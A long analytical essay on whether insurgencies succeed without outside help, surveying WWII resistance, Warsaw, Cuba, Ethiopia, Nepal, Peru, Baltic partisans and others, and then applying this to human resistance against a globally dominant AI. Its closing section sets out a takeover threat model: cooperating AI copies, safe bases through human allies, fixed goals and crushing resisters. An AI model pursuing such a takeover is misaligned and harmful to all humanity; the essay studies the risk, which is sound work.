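In France the Allies timed the supplies to their own landings. The British chiefs of staff had told SOE to avoid large, premature risings, and the American special squadrons had made only 29 supply flights to France by 1 March 1944. In July, the month after the Normandy landings, they made 397.

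A week after the Normandy landings, Allied headquarters heard that about 16,000 of the Maquis, France's rural guerrillas, had weapons and another 31,800 were waiting for them. The Americans diverted heavy bombers from raids on Germany to drop 8,948 containers of supplies in four mass operations between 25 June and 9 September. The Maquis blocked railways, delayed German troops on their way to Normandy, and guarded the flank of the army that landed in the south in August.

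The same weapons did far less for people who had no army near them. On the Vercors, a plateau in the south-east, the entire population was in revolt. On 14 July, 72 American bombers dropped 860 containers there. The defenders had asked for heavy weapons but did not get them. A week later German troops landed by glider, and within days they overran the plateau and killed more than 600 fighters and about 200 civilians. The Allies did not land on the south coast until 15 August.

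### Italy and the BBC

After Italy surrendered, Germany occupied the north and centre of the country. The number of Italian partisans grew from a few thousand in the autumn of 1943 to tens of thousands a year later, and most of this growth came before Allied supplies arrived in large amounts. The Allies gave priority to Yugoslavia and France, and deliveries to Italy rose sharply only in November 1944.

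Many partisans had a radio, and *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) tested how the BBC's Italian broadcasts affected them. The broadcasts gave reliable news and carried coded phrases, such as "The hen laid an egg", that announced weapons drops or warned of Allied attacks.

The BBC's medium-wave signal reached Italy by bouncing off a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere. Sunspots change that layer differently from place to place, so the signal in a given town grew stronger or weaker for reasons that neither the partisans nor the Germans controlled. Gagliarducci and colleagues estimated the signal's strength in each municipality for each month, then compared each municipality with itself over time, allowing for events that affected the whole country.

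No one had recorded partisan attacks month by month, so a study of BBC radio and the Italian resistance instead counted episodes in which German and Italian fascist forces killed people in response to resistance. A one-standard-deviation increase in BBC signal strength raised the number of these episodes by almost three times the monthly average. The effect was immediate and did not build up over time. It was stronger when the Allies were about to liberate a nearby city. Italian fascist radio and the Allied stations in southern Italy, which mostly broadcast propaganda, had no visible effect. The study concludes that the BBC helped by coordinating people who were already fighting and converted few others.

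This is unusually good evidence that outside help can cause resistance, since nobody chose where sunspots would improve radio reception. But reprisals are an indirect measure of what the partisans did, and they don't show whether partisan activity hurt the Germans. Some of the effect may also have come from the supplies, because the broadcasts told partisans when to collect them.

### The Warsaw Uprising

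The Home Army answered to Poland's government in exile in London and had long planned a national rising as the Germans retreated. Bines (2008), in *The Polish Country Section of the Special Operations Executive 1940–1946*, calls the Polish resistance the largest and most efficient in occupied Europe, but credits SOE with only a small part of its effectiveness.

In late July 1944 the Red Army was about 10 km from Warsaw. The Home Army's commander, Tadeusz Komorowski, code-named Bór, had an estimated 45,000 people in the Warsaw region, according to Chaisson, but probably only about one in ten had a firearm. Van Jaarsveldt, in *Die Warskou-Debakel*, adds that they had supplies for about ten days, so they waited until Soviet troops seemed about to enter the city. On 31 July Bór heard that Soviet tanks had broken through the last German defences, and he ordered the rising for the next day.

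The Poles also wanted to hold their capital before the Soviets arrived. Stalin had just recognised a rival, communist-led committee as Poland's administration and had dismissed the Home Army as insignificant. The Poles were therefore relying on the Red Army to defeat the Germans while trying to stop Stalin from deciding who governed Poland afterwards.

The insurgents took much of the city in the first days but not the bridges or the airfields. The Germans sent reinforcements, who murdered tens of thousands of civilians in the Wola district within a week. Bór asked the Allies for help on 3 August. Air Marshal John Slessor, who commanded the British air forces in the Mediterranean, thought the flights were unreasonable and wanted the Soviets to drop the supplies, but he had to send his crews.

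Aircrews flew for up to 12 hours at night from Brindisi to supply Warsaw, and crossed the burning city at a few hundred feet. Sergeant Lloyd Lyne, the only survivor of one crew, compared the glowing anti-aircraft shells to cricket balls on fire.

Möller counts 23 of 86 aircraft lost in the 1944 Warsaw airlift. The Polish flight lost seven of its 14. According to the Warsaw Rising Museum's *Warsaw Airlift 1944*, 257 airmen died, 245 of them Polish, British or South African. Möller must have left out some losses, because 23 aircraft would mean more than ten deaths per aircraft, and a crew was usually seven or eight. IWM's *Cricket balls that were on fire* (2015) gives 41 aircraft lost.

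Möller says these flights dropped 485 containers, or about 73 tonnes, and that the Germans captured large quantities. Weapons and Warfare reports that by early September Bór had acknowledged receiving 250 anti-tank launchers, 1,000 submachine guns and two million rounds of ammunition.

### Stalin's refusal

American bombers had been using three Soviet airfields since June. Landing there would have made flights to Warsaw much safer, because crews would not have had to fly back across occupied Europe. In mid-August the Soviet government refused to let them land. It called the rising's leaders reckless adventurers, and an appeal from Roosevelt and Churchill did not change its decision.

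The Soviet government agreed to the mission on 11 September, when the insurgents held only parts of Warsaw. A week later 107 American bombers dropped 1,284 containers in daylight. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* reports that 288 of these (22%), or possibly only 130 (10%), reached the Poles. The museum estimates 20%. Möller credits the Americans with 640, which is hard to reconcile with either estimate. Stalin seems to have personally refused a second mission on 2 October, the day the city surrendered.

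The Soviets began their own drops in mid-September. Tank Archives (2018), drawing on Soviet air force records, lists 2,243 flights by small biplanes, which delivered 2,667 rifles and submachine guns, 505 anti-tank rifles and 41,780 grenades. The Soviets lost only 14 aircraft. Poles complained that many loads fell without parachutes and broke. Still, judging by these figures, drops seem to have been much easier from a nearby airfield.

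The museum estimates that up to 180,000 people died, and the American official history gives a figure of perhaps 250,000. Most of the dead were civilians. The Germans expelled the survivors and demolished most of what was left.

### Was the Soviet halt deliberate?

Those who think so, as the museum does, point out that the Home Army was the main obstacle to a communist Poland, and that the Germans were destroying it. Soviet police had already arrested Home Army soldiers who had helped the Red Army take Wilno in July. Refusing the airfields fits the same policy, and the Soviets could easily have reversed that decision. In mid-September Soviet troops took Praga, the part of Warsaw on the east bank of the Vistula, and stayed there until January.

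The argument that the Soviet halt was forced rests on the state of the front. The Red Army had advanced several hundred kilometres in less than six weeks and had outrun its supplies. As the rising began, German armour counter-attacked north-east of Warsaw and badly damaged the Soviet tank army leading the advance. An assault across a wide river into a defended city would have caused heavy casualties even among fresh troops. In September, Polish units under Soviet command crossed the Vistula to join the insurgents and lost heavily before they withdrew.

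Both explanations are probably right, but for different stages of the Warsaw rising. The Red Army could hardly have taken the city in the first days of August. By September it had had time to recover, and Stalin chose to put his effort elsewhere. There was no military need to refuse landing rights to Allied supply planes, so that refusal is the best evidence that he was content to see the rising fail.

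Allied supplies helped the Polish insurgents in Warsaw fight for 63 days with stocks meant for ten, as did the weapons they captured or made. Zaremba (1947) argues in *The Warsaw Commune* that the drops strengthened the insurgents but could not give them victory. This is more convincing than Möller's view that the flights "meant the difference between survival and defeat", because the rising was defeated.

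### How much was resistance worth?

The British military historian John Keegan thought that resistance contributed little to Germany's defeat and that the losses in its great risings far outweighed what they achieved. Bines quotes another historian's view that SOE did the Poles "little good and much harm", but rejects it as extremely harsh, citing the Poles' own messages of thanks. M. R. D. Foot, who wrote the British official history of SOE in France, and Eisenhower, the Allied commander in the west, both rated resistance much higher than Keegan did. Eisenhower's headquarters estimated that the French resistance was worth 15 divisions.

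That last number is hard to check, and Allied commanders had reasons to be generous to the French. The Italian estimate is more modest. Partisans in the north-west kept an estimated 40,000 German and Italian fascist troops on police duty, but these were second- and third-rate troops who might have been little use at the front. Keegan's criticism is weaker against intelligence, sabotage and the rescue of airmen, which needed far fewer people than a rising did.

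Supplies and nearby armies usually came together, but the risings below had them in different combinations.

| Rising | Allied supplies | Nearest Allied army | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savoy, January 1944 | Ran out after eight days of fighting | None in France | Guerrillas dispersed |
| Vercors, July 1944 | A mass drop of light weapons | Normandy, some 600 km away | Germans crushed it |
| Warsaw, August–October 1944 | Small, late and mostly lost | A few kilometres away, but halted | Germans destroyed the city |
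| Around Piacenza, Italy, December 1944 | The largest yet in Italy | Halted in the mountains to the south | Germans scattered some 7,000 partisans |
| Northern Italy, April 1945 | Large, with many captured arms | Advancing fast | Partisans took over cities as the Germans retreated |

These are only a handful of cases, but in all of them the outcome followed the movement of Allied armies more closely than the amount of supplies. Warsaw's insurgents had an Allied army closer to them than any of the others did, and they were defeated when it stopped advancing. Supplies had more effect on how many people could take part and how long they could last than on whether they won.

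Yugoslavia is the best counterexample. The Partisans held large areas in 1942 and 1943 with hardly any supplies and no Allied army in the country. They had mountains and good organisation, and the occupiers kept their best troops elsewhere. But even they got their biggest windfall of weapons because Allied armies had forced Italy out of the war. The partisans who fought on against Soviet rule in Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic states after 1944 could not expect an Allied army to arrive.

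## Has any insurgency lasted or won without outside help?

Only one insurgency in RAND's counts won without outside support, and RAND doesn't name it. The appendix lists all 89 insurgencies and how they ended, but not how RAND classified each group's support. Cuba is the most likely candidate, because most of the other winners had well-known state sponsors. Lawrence likewise counts seven "primarily indigenous" winners without naming them.

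RAND's classification is also loose. Its researchers counted foreign help only if they judged it materially significant, so a group that received one planeload of rifles could still count as unsupported.

The record also depends on which conflicts are counted. RAND started from Fearon and Laitin's list and dropped 51 conflicts, saying many were closer to coups or spontaneous risings. But four of the 51 were long guerrilla wars against Soviet rule in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Ukraine, which the rebels lost with almost no outside help. Adding these would lower the unsupported insurgents' record from one win in 13 decided cases to one in 17. RAND also dropped Uganda's National Resistance Army, which won with very little help. Adding it too would make the record two in 18, or 11%.

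Rubin and Malone name three groups that fought long, deadly wars without foreign support: Peru's Shining Path, the Tigray People's Liberation Front in Ethiopia, and Nepal's Maoists. Cuba's rebels usually appear on such lists too. All four got something from abroad, though seldom from a state that wanted them to win.

### Cuba

Fidel Castro first attacked Fulgencio Batista's dictatorship in 1953, with a raid on an army barracks that ended with most of his men dead and Castro in prison. After his release he went to Mexico, gathered a small force of Cuban exiles, and sailed for Cuba with about 80 men in November 1956. Only some 20 of them survived the army's first attacks and reached the Sierra Maestra mountains, according to *Cuban Revolution 1956–59* (Rhodes, 2023).

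Rhodes records the rebels as having no foreign sanctuary, because the definition requires a bordering country and Cuba is an island. But Mexico had sheltered the movement when it was weakest. Castro had toured the United States to raise money from Cuban emigrants, and Carlos Prío, the president Batista had overthrown, helped pay for the boat. In March 1958 a plane brought arms from Costa Rica, and Venezuela sent more late in the year. These deliveries were small, and the rebels took many of their weapons from Batista's army.

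Batista's army had about 30,000 soldiers. He kept more than half of his security forces in the cities, and Rhodes thinks Batista's use of torture made soldiers of all ranks less loyal. In the summer of 1958 Batista sent around 10,000 troops into the Sierra Maestra against perhaps 300 guerrillas. The offensive failed, and by Castro's count the rebels captured more than 400 soldiers and about 500 weapons.

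The United States stopped sending Batista arms in March 1958, but he could still buy them from Britain and the Dominican Republic, so his army didn't run out. The embargo probably hurt him more by showing his officers that Washington had given up on him. RAND treats the defection of officers that year as the turning point of the war. Batista fled on 1 January 1959.

Rhodes wrote the Cuban case for a US Army War College project, which Strategic Studies Institute's *SOIC Conflict Studies* summarises. The project compared 53 wars since 1945 and found five conditions in virtually every government defeat:

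- Less than 85% of the population identified with the nation.
- Less than 85% thought the government legitimate.
- The government failed to isolate at least 85% of the population from the rebels.
- The rebels had a lasting foreign sanctuary.
- The government had no dependable security forces when the war began.

Rhodes scores Cuba as meeting only the second and third conditions, yet says that the case supports the theory. Cuba looks more like an exception, and it suggests that rebels can win without a foreign sanctuary if the government has lost the public.

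### Eritrea and Tigray

Eritreans fought Ethiopia for independence from 1961 to 1991. Syria, Iraq and other states armed or trained some of the early fighters. The Eritrean People's Liberation Front, which dominated the later part of the war, got little support from any state after the Soviet Union sided with Ethiopia in the late 1970s. It relied largely on captured equipment. In March 1988 it overran the Ethiopian army's regional headquarters at Afabet and took large stocks of ammunition, along with tanks and heavy guns that its workshops in the northern mountains repaired.

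The front still depended on Sudan. Refugees and wounded fighters went out that way, and food from Western charities came in, usually at night because Ethiopian aircraft attacked the roads by day. Eritreans working abroad also sent money.

The Tigrayan front began its revolt in neighbouring Tigray in 1975, with early training from the Eritreans. The two movements quarrelled, and in 1985, during a famine, the Eritreans closed the road the Tigrayans used to reach Sudan. The Tigrayans mobilised some 100,000 peasants to build another. Few rebel movements could have organised that many people, but the Tigrayans still needed a route to a neighbouring country.

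Both fronts won in May 1991, two years after Gorbachev cut Soviet aid to Ethiopia. The rebels were already gaining ground before the cut, having won at Afabet. The Ethiopian army was also falling apart from within. Senior officers tried to overthrow Mengistu in May 1989, and he later had a dozen generals executed.

### Nepal and Uganda

Nepal's Maoists started their war against the monarchy in 1996 with a few old rifles, and captured most of their later weapons from the police and army. After the war, UN monitors verified about 19,600 fighters but registered only about 3,500 weapons, roughly one for every six fighters. The Maoists probably hid some, but they were clearly short of guns.

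India called Nepal's Maoists terrorists and armed the Nepalese army. But people can cross the 1,800 km border without a passport, and the Maoists' leader, Prachanda, spent most of the war in India. India was close to an involuntary sanctuary, though it could probably have done more to find him.

Nepal's Maoists controlled much of the countryside but could not take the capital, Kathmandu. In February 2005 King Gyanendra dismissed the government and took direct control. India and Britain suspended military aid, and that November the political parties he had shut out made a pact with the Maoists in New Delhi. Mass protests forced the king to give way in April 2006. The Maoists signed a peace agreement that year and won the most seats in the 2008 election, and the new assembly abolished the monarchy. Unarmed protesters in the cities did at least as much as the guerrillas to bring this about.

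Uganda's National Resistance Army may be the best example of an insurgency that won with little outside help. Its leader, Yoweri Museveni, started in February 1981 with about 40 people and 27 guns. For most of the war his army fought in farmland north of Kampala, the capital, without a base in a neighbouring country. Libya did send some rifles, and Museveni had earlier organised fighters in exile in Tanzania. Government soldiers massacred civilians in the area, which brought him recruits. In July 1985, army officers overthrew President Milton Obote after a quarrel between ethnic factions. Museveni's army captured Kampala the following January.

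### Shining Path

Shining Path, which began its war in Peru in 1980, had no state sponsor and did not want one. It despised the governments of China, the Soviet Union and Cuba as traitors to communism. Its fighters stole dynamite from mines and guns from the police. From the mid-1980s they also charged cocaine traffickers thousands of dollars for each flight out of the Upper Huallaga valley, so foreign drug buyers indirectly paid for part of the war.

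Shining Path's failure in Peru shows that a weak government is not enough for an insurgency to win. By 1990 prices were rising by thousands of per cent a year, and the army had a record of massacres. But Shining Path murdered village leaders and anyone else who resisted it. A truth commission later estimated that about 69,000 people died in the conflict, and blamed Shining Path for just over half of the deaths reported to it.

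Peasants formed self-defence patrols, and the army gave them shotguns. Shining Path attacked the villages that joined, but more kept joining. A Peruvian scholar quoted by RAND said that by 1990 the guerrillas were stuck in "a kind of trench warfare against the peasants". They had lost the support of the local population, which an insurgency needs most when it has no outside sponsor.

In September 1992 police found Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in a house in Lima, and the movement soon broke up, though remnants resumed fighting within a decade. Such captures seem to help governments win. In RAND's counts, governments that removed a dominant military leader won eight of 11 decided cases, while those that faced such a leader but did not remove him won six of 21. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of removing a leader, because a government that is already winning can catch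 people more easily. Still, a refuge abroad might have kept Guzmán free, as refuge in India did for Prachanda.

### Partisans inside the Soviet Union

The rebels who fought Soviet rule after 1944 had far less outside help than any of these groups. When the Red Army drove the Germans out of the Baltic countries and western Ukraine, tens of thousands of men went into the forests. Some were avoiding conscription or arrest, and some had served the Germans. They had plenty of weapons at first, left by the two armies that had just fought there, but nobody replaced what they used. All the neighbouring countries were under Soviet control.

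Lithuania had about 30,000 armed partisans at their peak in 1945, and around 50,000 people probably served over the whole war. About 20,000 of them died. Latvia and Estonia had smaller movements, perhaps 10,000 or more fighters each over the years. The Ukrainian Insurgent Army had some 25,000 to 40,000 fighters at its peak. It had murdered tens of thousands of Polish civilians during the German occupation, which ended any chance of wide Polish help.

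Soviet authorities claimed to have killed 153,000 people, arrested 134,000 and deported 203,000 in western Ukraine between 1944 and 1952. The number killed is several times the rebels' peak strength, so it must include many replacement fighters, many unarmed people, or both.

The Soviet security forces began with large sweeps by troops, then turned to methods that cut the partisans off from the population:

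- They deported the families of partisans and of people who fed them. In March 1949 they sent about 90,000 people from the three Baltic countries to Siberia and other remote regions within a few days.
- The state took over the farms. A farmer who owned grain could leave some for the partisans, but a collective farm's managers had to account for it. In Estonia the share of farms in collectives rose from 8% to 64% in the month around the deportations.
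- Local men joined armed units that guarded villages and hunted partisans whom they often knew.
- Amnesties drew fighters out of the forest. The police then sent some of them back, posing as partisans, to find the others.

The last point is particularly damaging to a small movement, because any stranger who asks for shelter, or any old comrade, might be working for the police.

Organised resistance had mostly ended by 1953. Soviet forces killed the Ukrainian commander, Roman Shukhevych, in March 1950 and captured the Lithuanian commander, Jonas Žemaitis, in May 1953. A few individuals hid for decades longer. The partisans lasted up to nine years without a refuge abroad or a regular source of supplies, about as long as RAND's median insurgency. But they were a small and shrinking force for about half that time, and never came close to expelling the Soviet army.

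### The British and American agents

Many partisans fought on because they expected Britain and the United States to go to war with the Soviet Union. That war never came, but from 1949 Britain's MI6 landed agents on the Baltic coast by boat, and the CIA parachuted others into Lithuania and Ukraine. There were dozens of these agents, and their main job was to gather intelligence, not to arm a revolt.

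Soviet intelligence controlled much of the operation almost from the start. In Latvia it forced captured agents to radio that they were safe, and its officers set up a fake partisan group to meet new ones. The new arrivals lived in forest bunkers with men they believed were partisans, and they sent home encouraging reports. MI6 then sent more people and money. Kim Philby, a Soviet spy who was MI6's representative in Washington from 1949 to 1951, knew about the missions too.

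The missions also put genuine partisans at risk. Juozas Lukša had escaped from Lithuania to seek Western help, and the CIA dropped him back into the country in October 1950. The next year Soviet security captured another CIA-trained Lithuanian and used him to lure Lukša to his death in an ambush.

Even without the deception, a few dozen agents with radios could hardly have changed the result. When the Allies dropped thousands of tons of supplies to Yugoslavia, they controlled the air and had airfields a short flight away. They had neither advantage in Lithuania, and they did not want to start a third world war.

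The Baltic countries regained independence in 1991 by other means. Gorbachev's reforms allowed mass movements to organise openly, and in August 1989 up to two million people formed a human chain across the three countries. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990. Soviet troops killed 14 people in Vilnius the following January, but Moscow did not resume the methods of 1949. It recognised all three countries in September 1991, after a failed coup had wrecked the central government. Ukrainians voted for independence that December.

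### Malaya and Kenya

The communists who rebelled against British rule in Malaya in 1948 had around 8,000 fighters at their peak, most of them ethnic Chinese. Neither China nor the Soviet Union sent them significant supplies. Their first weapons were largely Japanese arms and British ones they had acquired during the Second World War, when they were Britain's allies.

The British in Malaya moved about half a million rural people, mostly Chinese, into guarded villages and built up a volunteer Home Guard, which by some reports reached 250,000. They promised independence and granted it in 1957, which removed the rebels' best argument. The remaining guerrillas withdrew to the Thai border. Refuge in Thailand kept a few hundred alive until a peace agreement in 1989, but it gained them nothing.

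The Mau Mau rebels in Kenya, who were mostly Kikuyu, had even less outside help. The neighbouring territories were British colonies or did nothing to help, and most fighters had home-made guns or none. From 1952 the British killed at least 11,000 rebels by their own count, forced about a million Kikuyu into guarded villages, and held tens of thousands in camps where torture was common. They had broken the revolt by the end of 1956. Kenya became independent in 1963.

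RAND scores Kenya as a government victory, although Britain gave up the country seven years later. It was the rebels' only defeat in the nine decided cases RAND counts where they fought for independence or majority rule. RAND attributes the rebels' success in these cases partly to the end of colonial rule almost everywhere. Rebels who sought to break away from an established state, or to gain autonomy within one, won only six of 19.

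### When rebels win with little help

O'Neill, quoted by RAND, thought that rebels without sanctuary in a neighbouring country had to hope for an incompetent government and a demoralised army. The historical record mostly supports this.

| Insurgency | Help from abroad | The government's foreign backer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba | Refuge in Mexico, exiles' money, a few arms flights | United States, which stopped arms in 1958 | Rebels won |
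| Eritrea and Tigray | Route through Sudan, emigrants' money, some early arms | Soviet Union, which cut aid in 1989 | Rebels won |
| Uganda | Some Libyan rifles | Several, none of them decisive | Rebels won |
| Nepal | Leaders hidden in India | India and Britain, which suspended military aid in 2005 | Settlement, then power through elections |
| Peru | Cocaine buyers | United States, which suspended most aid in 1992 | Rebels lost |
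| Baltic countries and Ukraine | A few dozen agents | None needed | Rebels lost |
| Malaya | Leftover wartime weapons, later a refuge in Thailand | Ruled by Britain | Rebels lost |
| Kenya | Almost none | Ruled by Britain | Rebels lost, but Britain left |

In all four cases where the rebels reached power, the government or its army had split. Batista's officers stopped fighting for him, Ethiopian generals attempted a coup, Ugandan generals carried one out, and Nepal's king drove the legal parties into an alliance with the Maoists. Peru shows that a weak government is not enough, because people must also prefer the rebels to the state.

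Defections can partly replace a sponsor, since a soldier who changes sides brings training and often a rifle. Suppose an army of 30,000 faces 300 guerrillas, as in Cuba. If 3% of the soldiers join the guerrillas, the guerrilla force grows from 300 to 1,200. The army barely shrinks, but its commanders no longer know which soldiers to trust. In the Baltic countries, most defections were from the partisans to the Soviet side, because few Soviet soldiers expected the partisans to win.

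*Paths to Victory* offers some statistical evidence that a government's will to fight matters. Insurgents won all 17 wars in which the researchers judged that the government or its forces lacked commitment, for example because officials put enriching themselves first. This perfect record is somewhat suspect, since a government that has collapsed is bound to look uncommitted afterwards.

The same study finds that brutality is usually a poor substitute. Of 33 governments that combined escalating repression with collective punishment, 23 lost. Its cases leave out the Soviet campaigns after 1944, which were among the harshest and succeeded. RAND quotes Record's view that even skilled insurgents can lose to "a strategy of barbarism" if they have no outside help. Stalin also had overwhelming numbers, no free press to report what his forces did, and no voters to object. Britain had enough troops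 to hold Kenya longer, but by 1960 its government no longer thought the colony was worth keeping.

Foreign states influenced most of the rebels' successes, even when they gave the rebels little. Batista fell ten months after losing American arms, Mengistu fell two years after Gorbachev cut Soviet aid, and Nepal's king gave way 14 months after India and Britain suspended military aid. Such losses were not always decisive, as Peru's government survived a similar one. Stalin did not depend on a foreign patron, so rebels against him could not benefit from a cutoff of this kind.

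## Would resistance to a globally dominant AI be weaker without an outside power?

The partisans who fought Soviet rule after 1944 were surrounded by closed borders and received almost no supplies from abroad, but the Soviet Union still had foreign rivals. A misaligned AI that controlled every state would have none.

No insurgency has faced a ruler of the whole world, so no historical case matches. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects comparisons that forecasters might use for an AI catastrophe, but concedes that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Past insurgencies can still help answer parts of the question, such as what happens to fighters who cannot replace their ammunition.

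### How an AI could come to rule everywhere

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems working together could defeat all of humanity, meaning that people could end up "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The argument, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, applies even if AI is not much cleverer than people. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so the computers that trained the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That number equals 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers. Karnofsky assumes that such a system arrives around 2036, and an earlier date would mean fewer copies.

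A common objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so none could overpower the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance would not help if the AIs had goals unlike ours and cooperated with each other, because what mattered would then be the combined strength of the AIs compared with that of people. The objection would still hold if the AIs did not cooperate.

During a takeover, the AIs would be the insurgents, and Karnofsky thinks they would need a safe base. Human allies might rent buildings and servers for them, or a government might agree to protect them, much as Pakistan protected the Taliban. If the base grew strong enough, it could deter attack, as many small countries do today. After a successful takeover, people would need a refuge instead.

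### Who would be left to resist?

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which people could regain control at an extremely high cost from cases in which they could not regain it at all. In the second kind of case, people might go extinct, but they could also live on indefinitely with no say in how the world is run.

Researchers disagree about how many people would survive an AI takeover. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt suggests that an AI might care slightly about keeping people alive, or might expect some other powerful being to reward it for doing so. But killing large numbers of people might also make a takeover easier. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, partly because people would fight back and so are unlikely to die merely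 as a side effect of the AI's industrial growth.

A 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building a rival AI. If that is right, the people most able to resist would be in the most danger. The rest of this section assumes that billions of people survive, the AI controls every army and police force, and some people take up arms against it.

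### World rule without rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan has considered how long a human dictatorship could last without foreign rivals. In essay extracts published by Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the last century were short-lived. Nazi Germany lost a war, while the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan argues that such a regime can last only if its future leaders believe in it. As long as freer countries exist, it must either let those leaders learn about them, which is demoralising, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would not have this problem, so Caplan considers movement towards one the great political danger.

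Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower, partly because it has in mind rule that never ends.

The overview *Stable totalitarianism* lists three things that have brought down totalitarian regimes: outside force, resistance at home, and changes in the rulers' values. A globally dominant AI would face no outside force. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could also prevent its goals from changing by storing an exact record of them and correcting any copy that drifted. They think that institutions built on such AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years if nobody outside could stop them. Resistance at home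 would then be the only one of the three threats left.

Caplan's argument applies less well to an AI than to a human dictator. Foreign countries weaken a dictatorship partly by disillusioning its future leaders, and an AI with fixed goals would have no successors to disillusion. The absence of foreign countries would therefore hurt its opponents less in this respect. One of Caplan's readers objected that a world government would also lack a foreign enemy to justify emergency powers, but a ruler needs such an enemy only if it depends on the public's consent.

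The legal scholar Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* that people could not escape a bad world government by moving away. This would also hurt insurgents, because they have often recruited among exiles.

### The argument in steps

The case for expecting a weak resistance runs as follows:

1. There would be no outside territory. Every refuge would be inside the AI's domain, and it could attack any of them without risking war with a host state.
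2. There would be no outside supplier, so no government could send money, weapons or instructors.
3. There would be no outside market. Resisters could not sell cocaine or diamonds abroad, receive emigrants' donations or buy from a foreign arms dealer.
4. No outside army could come to the rescue.
5. Insurgents who lacked most of this help have usually lost.
6. People resisting a globally dominant AI would therefore probably be weaker than most past insurgents.

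The first four steps follow from the definition of a globally dominant AI. Losing a foreign refuge would probably hurt the resisters' chances of survival most, and losing any hope of an allied army would hurt their chances of victory most. In occupied Europe, the success of an uprising depended largely on where the Allied armies were.

A globally dominant AI could also use all its forces against resisters, because it would have no border to close. France and Morocco both had to keep large forces along a border.

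The fifth step is the weakest, because sponsors choose whom to help and some unsupported groups may have been likely to lose anyway.

### When is rebellion worth starting?

Fearon and Laitin set out a simple model of civil war in *Civil War Termination*. The war proceeds in rounds, which one can think of as years. In each round the rebels may win, the government may win, or the war may continue. Rebellion is worth starting, compared with accepting no share of power, if

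p_R·π − p_G·d > c(1 − δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- p_R is the chance that the rebels win in a given round.
- p_G is the chance that the government wins in that round.
- π is the value of holding power for one round.
- d is the harm that the losers suffer in every round after their defeat, through prison, death or some other punishment.
- c is what a round of fighting costs each side.
- δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about the future. If it is 0.9, a benefit in the next round is worth 90% as much as the same benefit now.

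The left side is the rebels' expected gain from fighting, allowing for the risk of defeat. The right side is small for patient people, because they suffer the losses from a round of fighting once but live with its result for a long time.

If π = 1, d = 0.2, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, the right side is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The table shows three cases, with numbers chosen only for illustration. In this model, the rebels' chance of eventually winning is p_R / (p_R + p_G), and the war's average length is 1 / (p_R + p_G).

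| p_R | p_G | Left side | Worth starting? | Rebels' eventual chance of winning | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 | Yes | 33% | 7 rounds |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 − 0.02 = 0 | No | 17% | 8 rounds |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 − 0.008 = 0.012 | Yes, barely | 33% | 17 rounds |

The top and middle rows show the argument for weak resistance. Losing outside help cuts the rebels' chance of winning a round from 5% to 2%, so rebellion is no longer worthwhile.

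The bottom row shows how rebellion might still be worth starting without foreign powers. Fearon and Laitin count several kinds of events in these chances, including government victories that happen because a foreign power aids the government or abandons the rebels. Neither could happen in a world without foreign powers. If their absence lowers p_G from 0.10 to 0.04, rebellion is worth starting again. The rebels' eventual chance of winning is the same as in the top row, although the war lasts much longer.

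Their own cases offer some support for this. Of the 15 wars in their sample that ended after a change in foreign support, the change favoured the rebels in seven and the government in seven, counting the Pathet Lao in Laos as rebels. In the other, Chad, both sides lost help. Without such changes, governments would therefore have lost about as many opportunities as rebels.

But the bottom row depends on defeat being fairly mild, because with those chances rebellion is worth starting only if d is below 0.25. If people thought defeat was as bad as holding power was good, d would be 1 and the left side would be 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02. A ruler willing to kill the losers and their families could easily make defeat that bad.

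An AI's strength would also not depend much on foreign allies. If it had an even chance of crushing a revolt in any round (p_G = 0.5), people would need p_R above 0.11 even with d at 0.2, so a sponsor that raised p_R from 0.01 to 0.05 would not be enough. Against an AI that strong, losing outside help might make little difference, because people's position would be hopeless with or without it.

### People with nothing to lose

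In the model, the alternative to fighting is a peace in which the rebels get nothing but come to no harm. An AI might not offer that. Suppose it would imprison or kill people whether or not they resisted, so that they would suffer a loss of d = 0.2 in every round from now on. The loss from fighting is only 0.1 a round while it lasts, so rebellion would be worth starting even with no chance of winning, because it would postpone the larger loss.

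Some of the Baltic partisans were in roughly this position, since they had gone into the forests to avoid arrest. The number of people who resist is therefore weak evidence of their chances, and Levin's expectation that people would fight back is consistent with the view that they would probably lose.

The model also gives a reason an AI might not leave resisters alone after winning. In Fearon and Laitin's account, a victor destroys the losers out of prudence, because losers who could gain by rebelling again cannot credibly promise not to. The victor spares them only if destroying them is too difficult, for example because they have terrain that is easy to defend or strong support among the population. An AI would have less reason to fear people who could not fight at all, so a weak resistance might be safer than a moderately strong one.

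### An opponent that may not tire or split

Rebels who got what they wanted with little foreign help usually faced a divided government or, as in Kenya, a foreign ruler that no longer wanted to stay. An AI would have no voters, conscripts or newspapers that could turn against the war. If it consisted of many copies with the same goals, its forces might never mutiny. This is the best reason to expect human resistance to do worse than past insurgencies, and it has little to do with foreign help.

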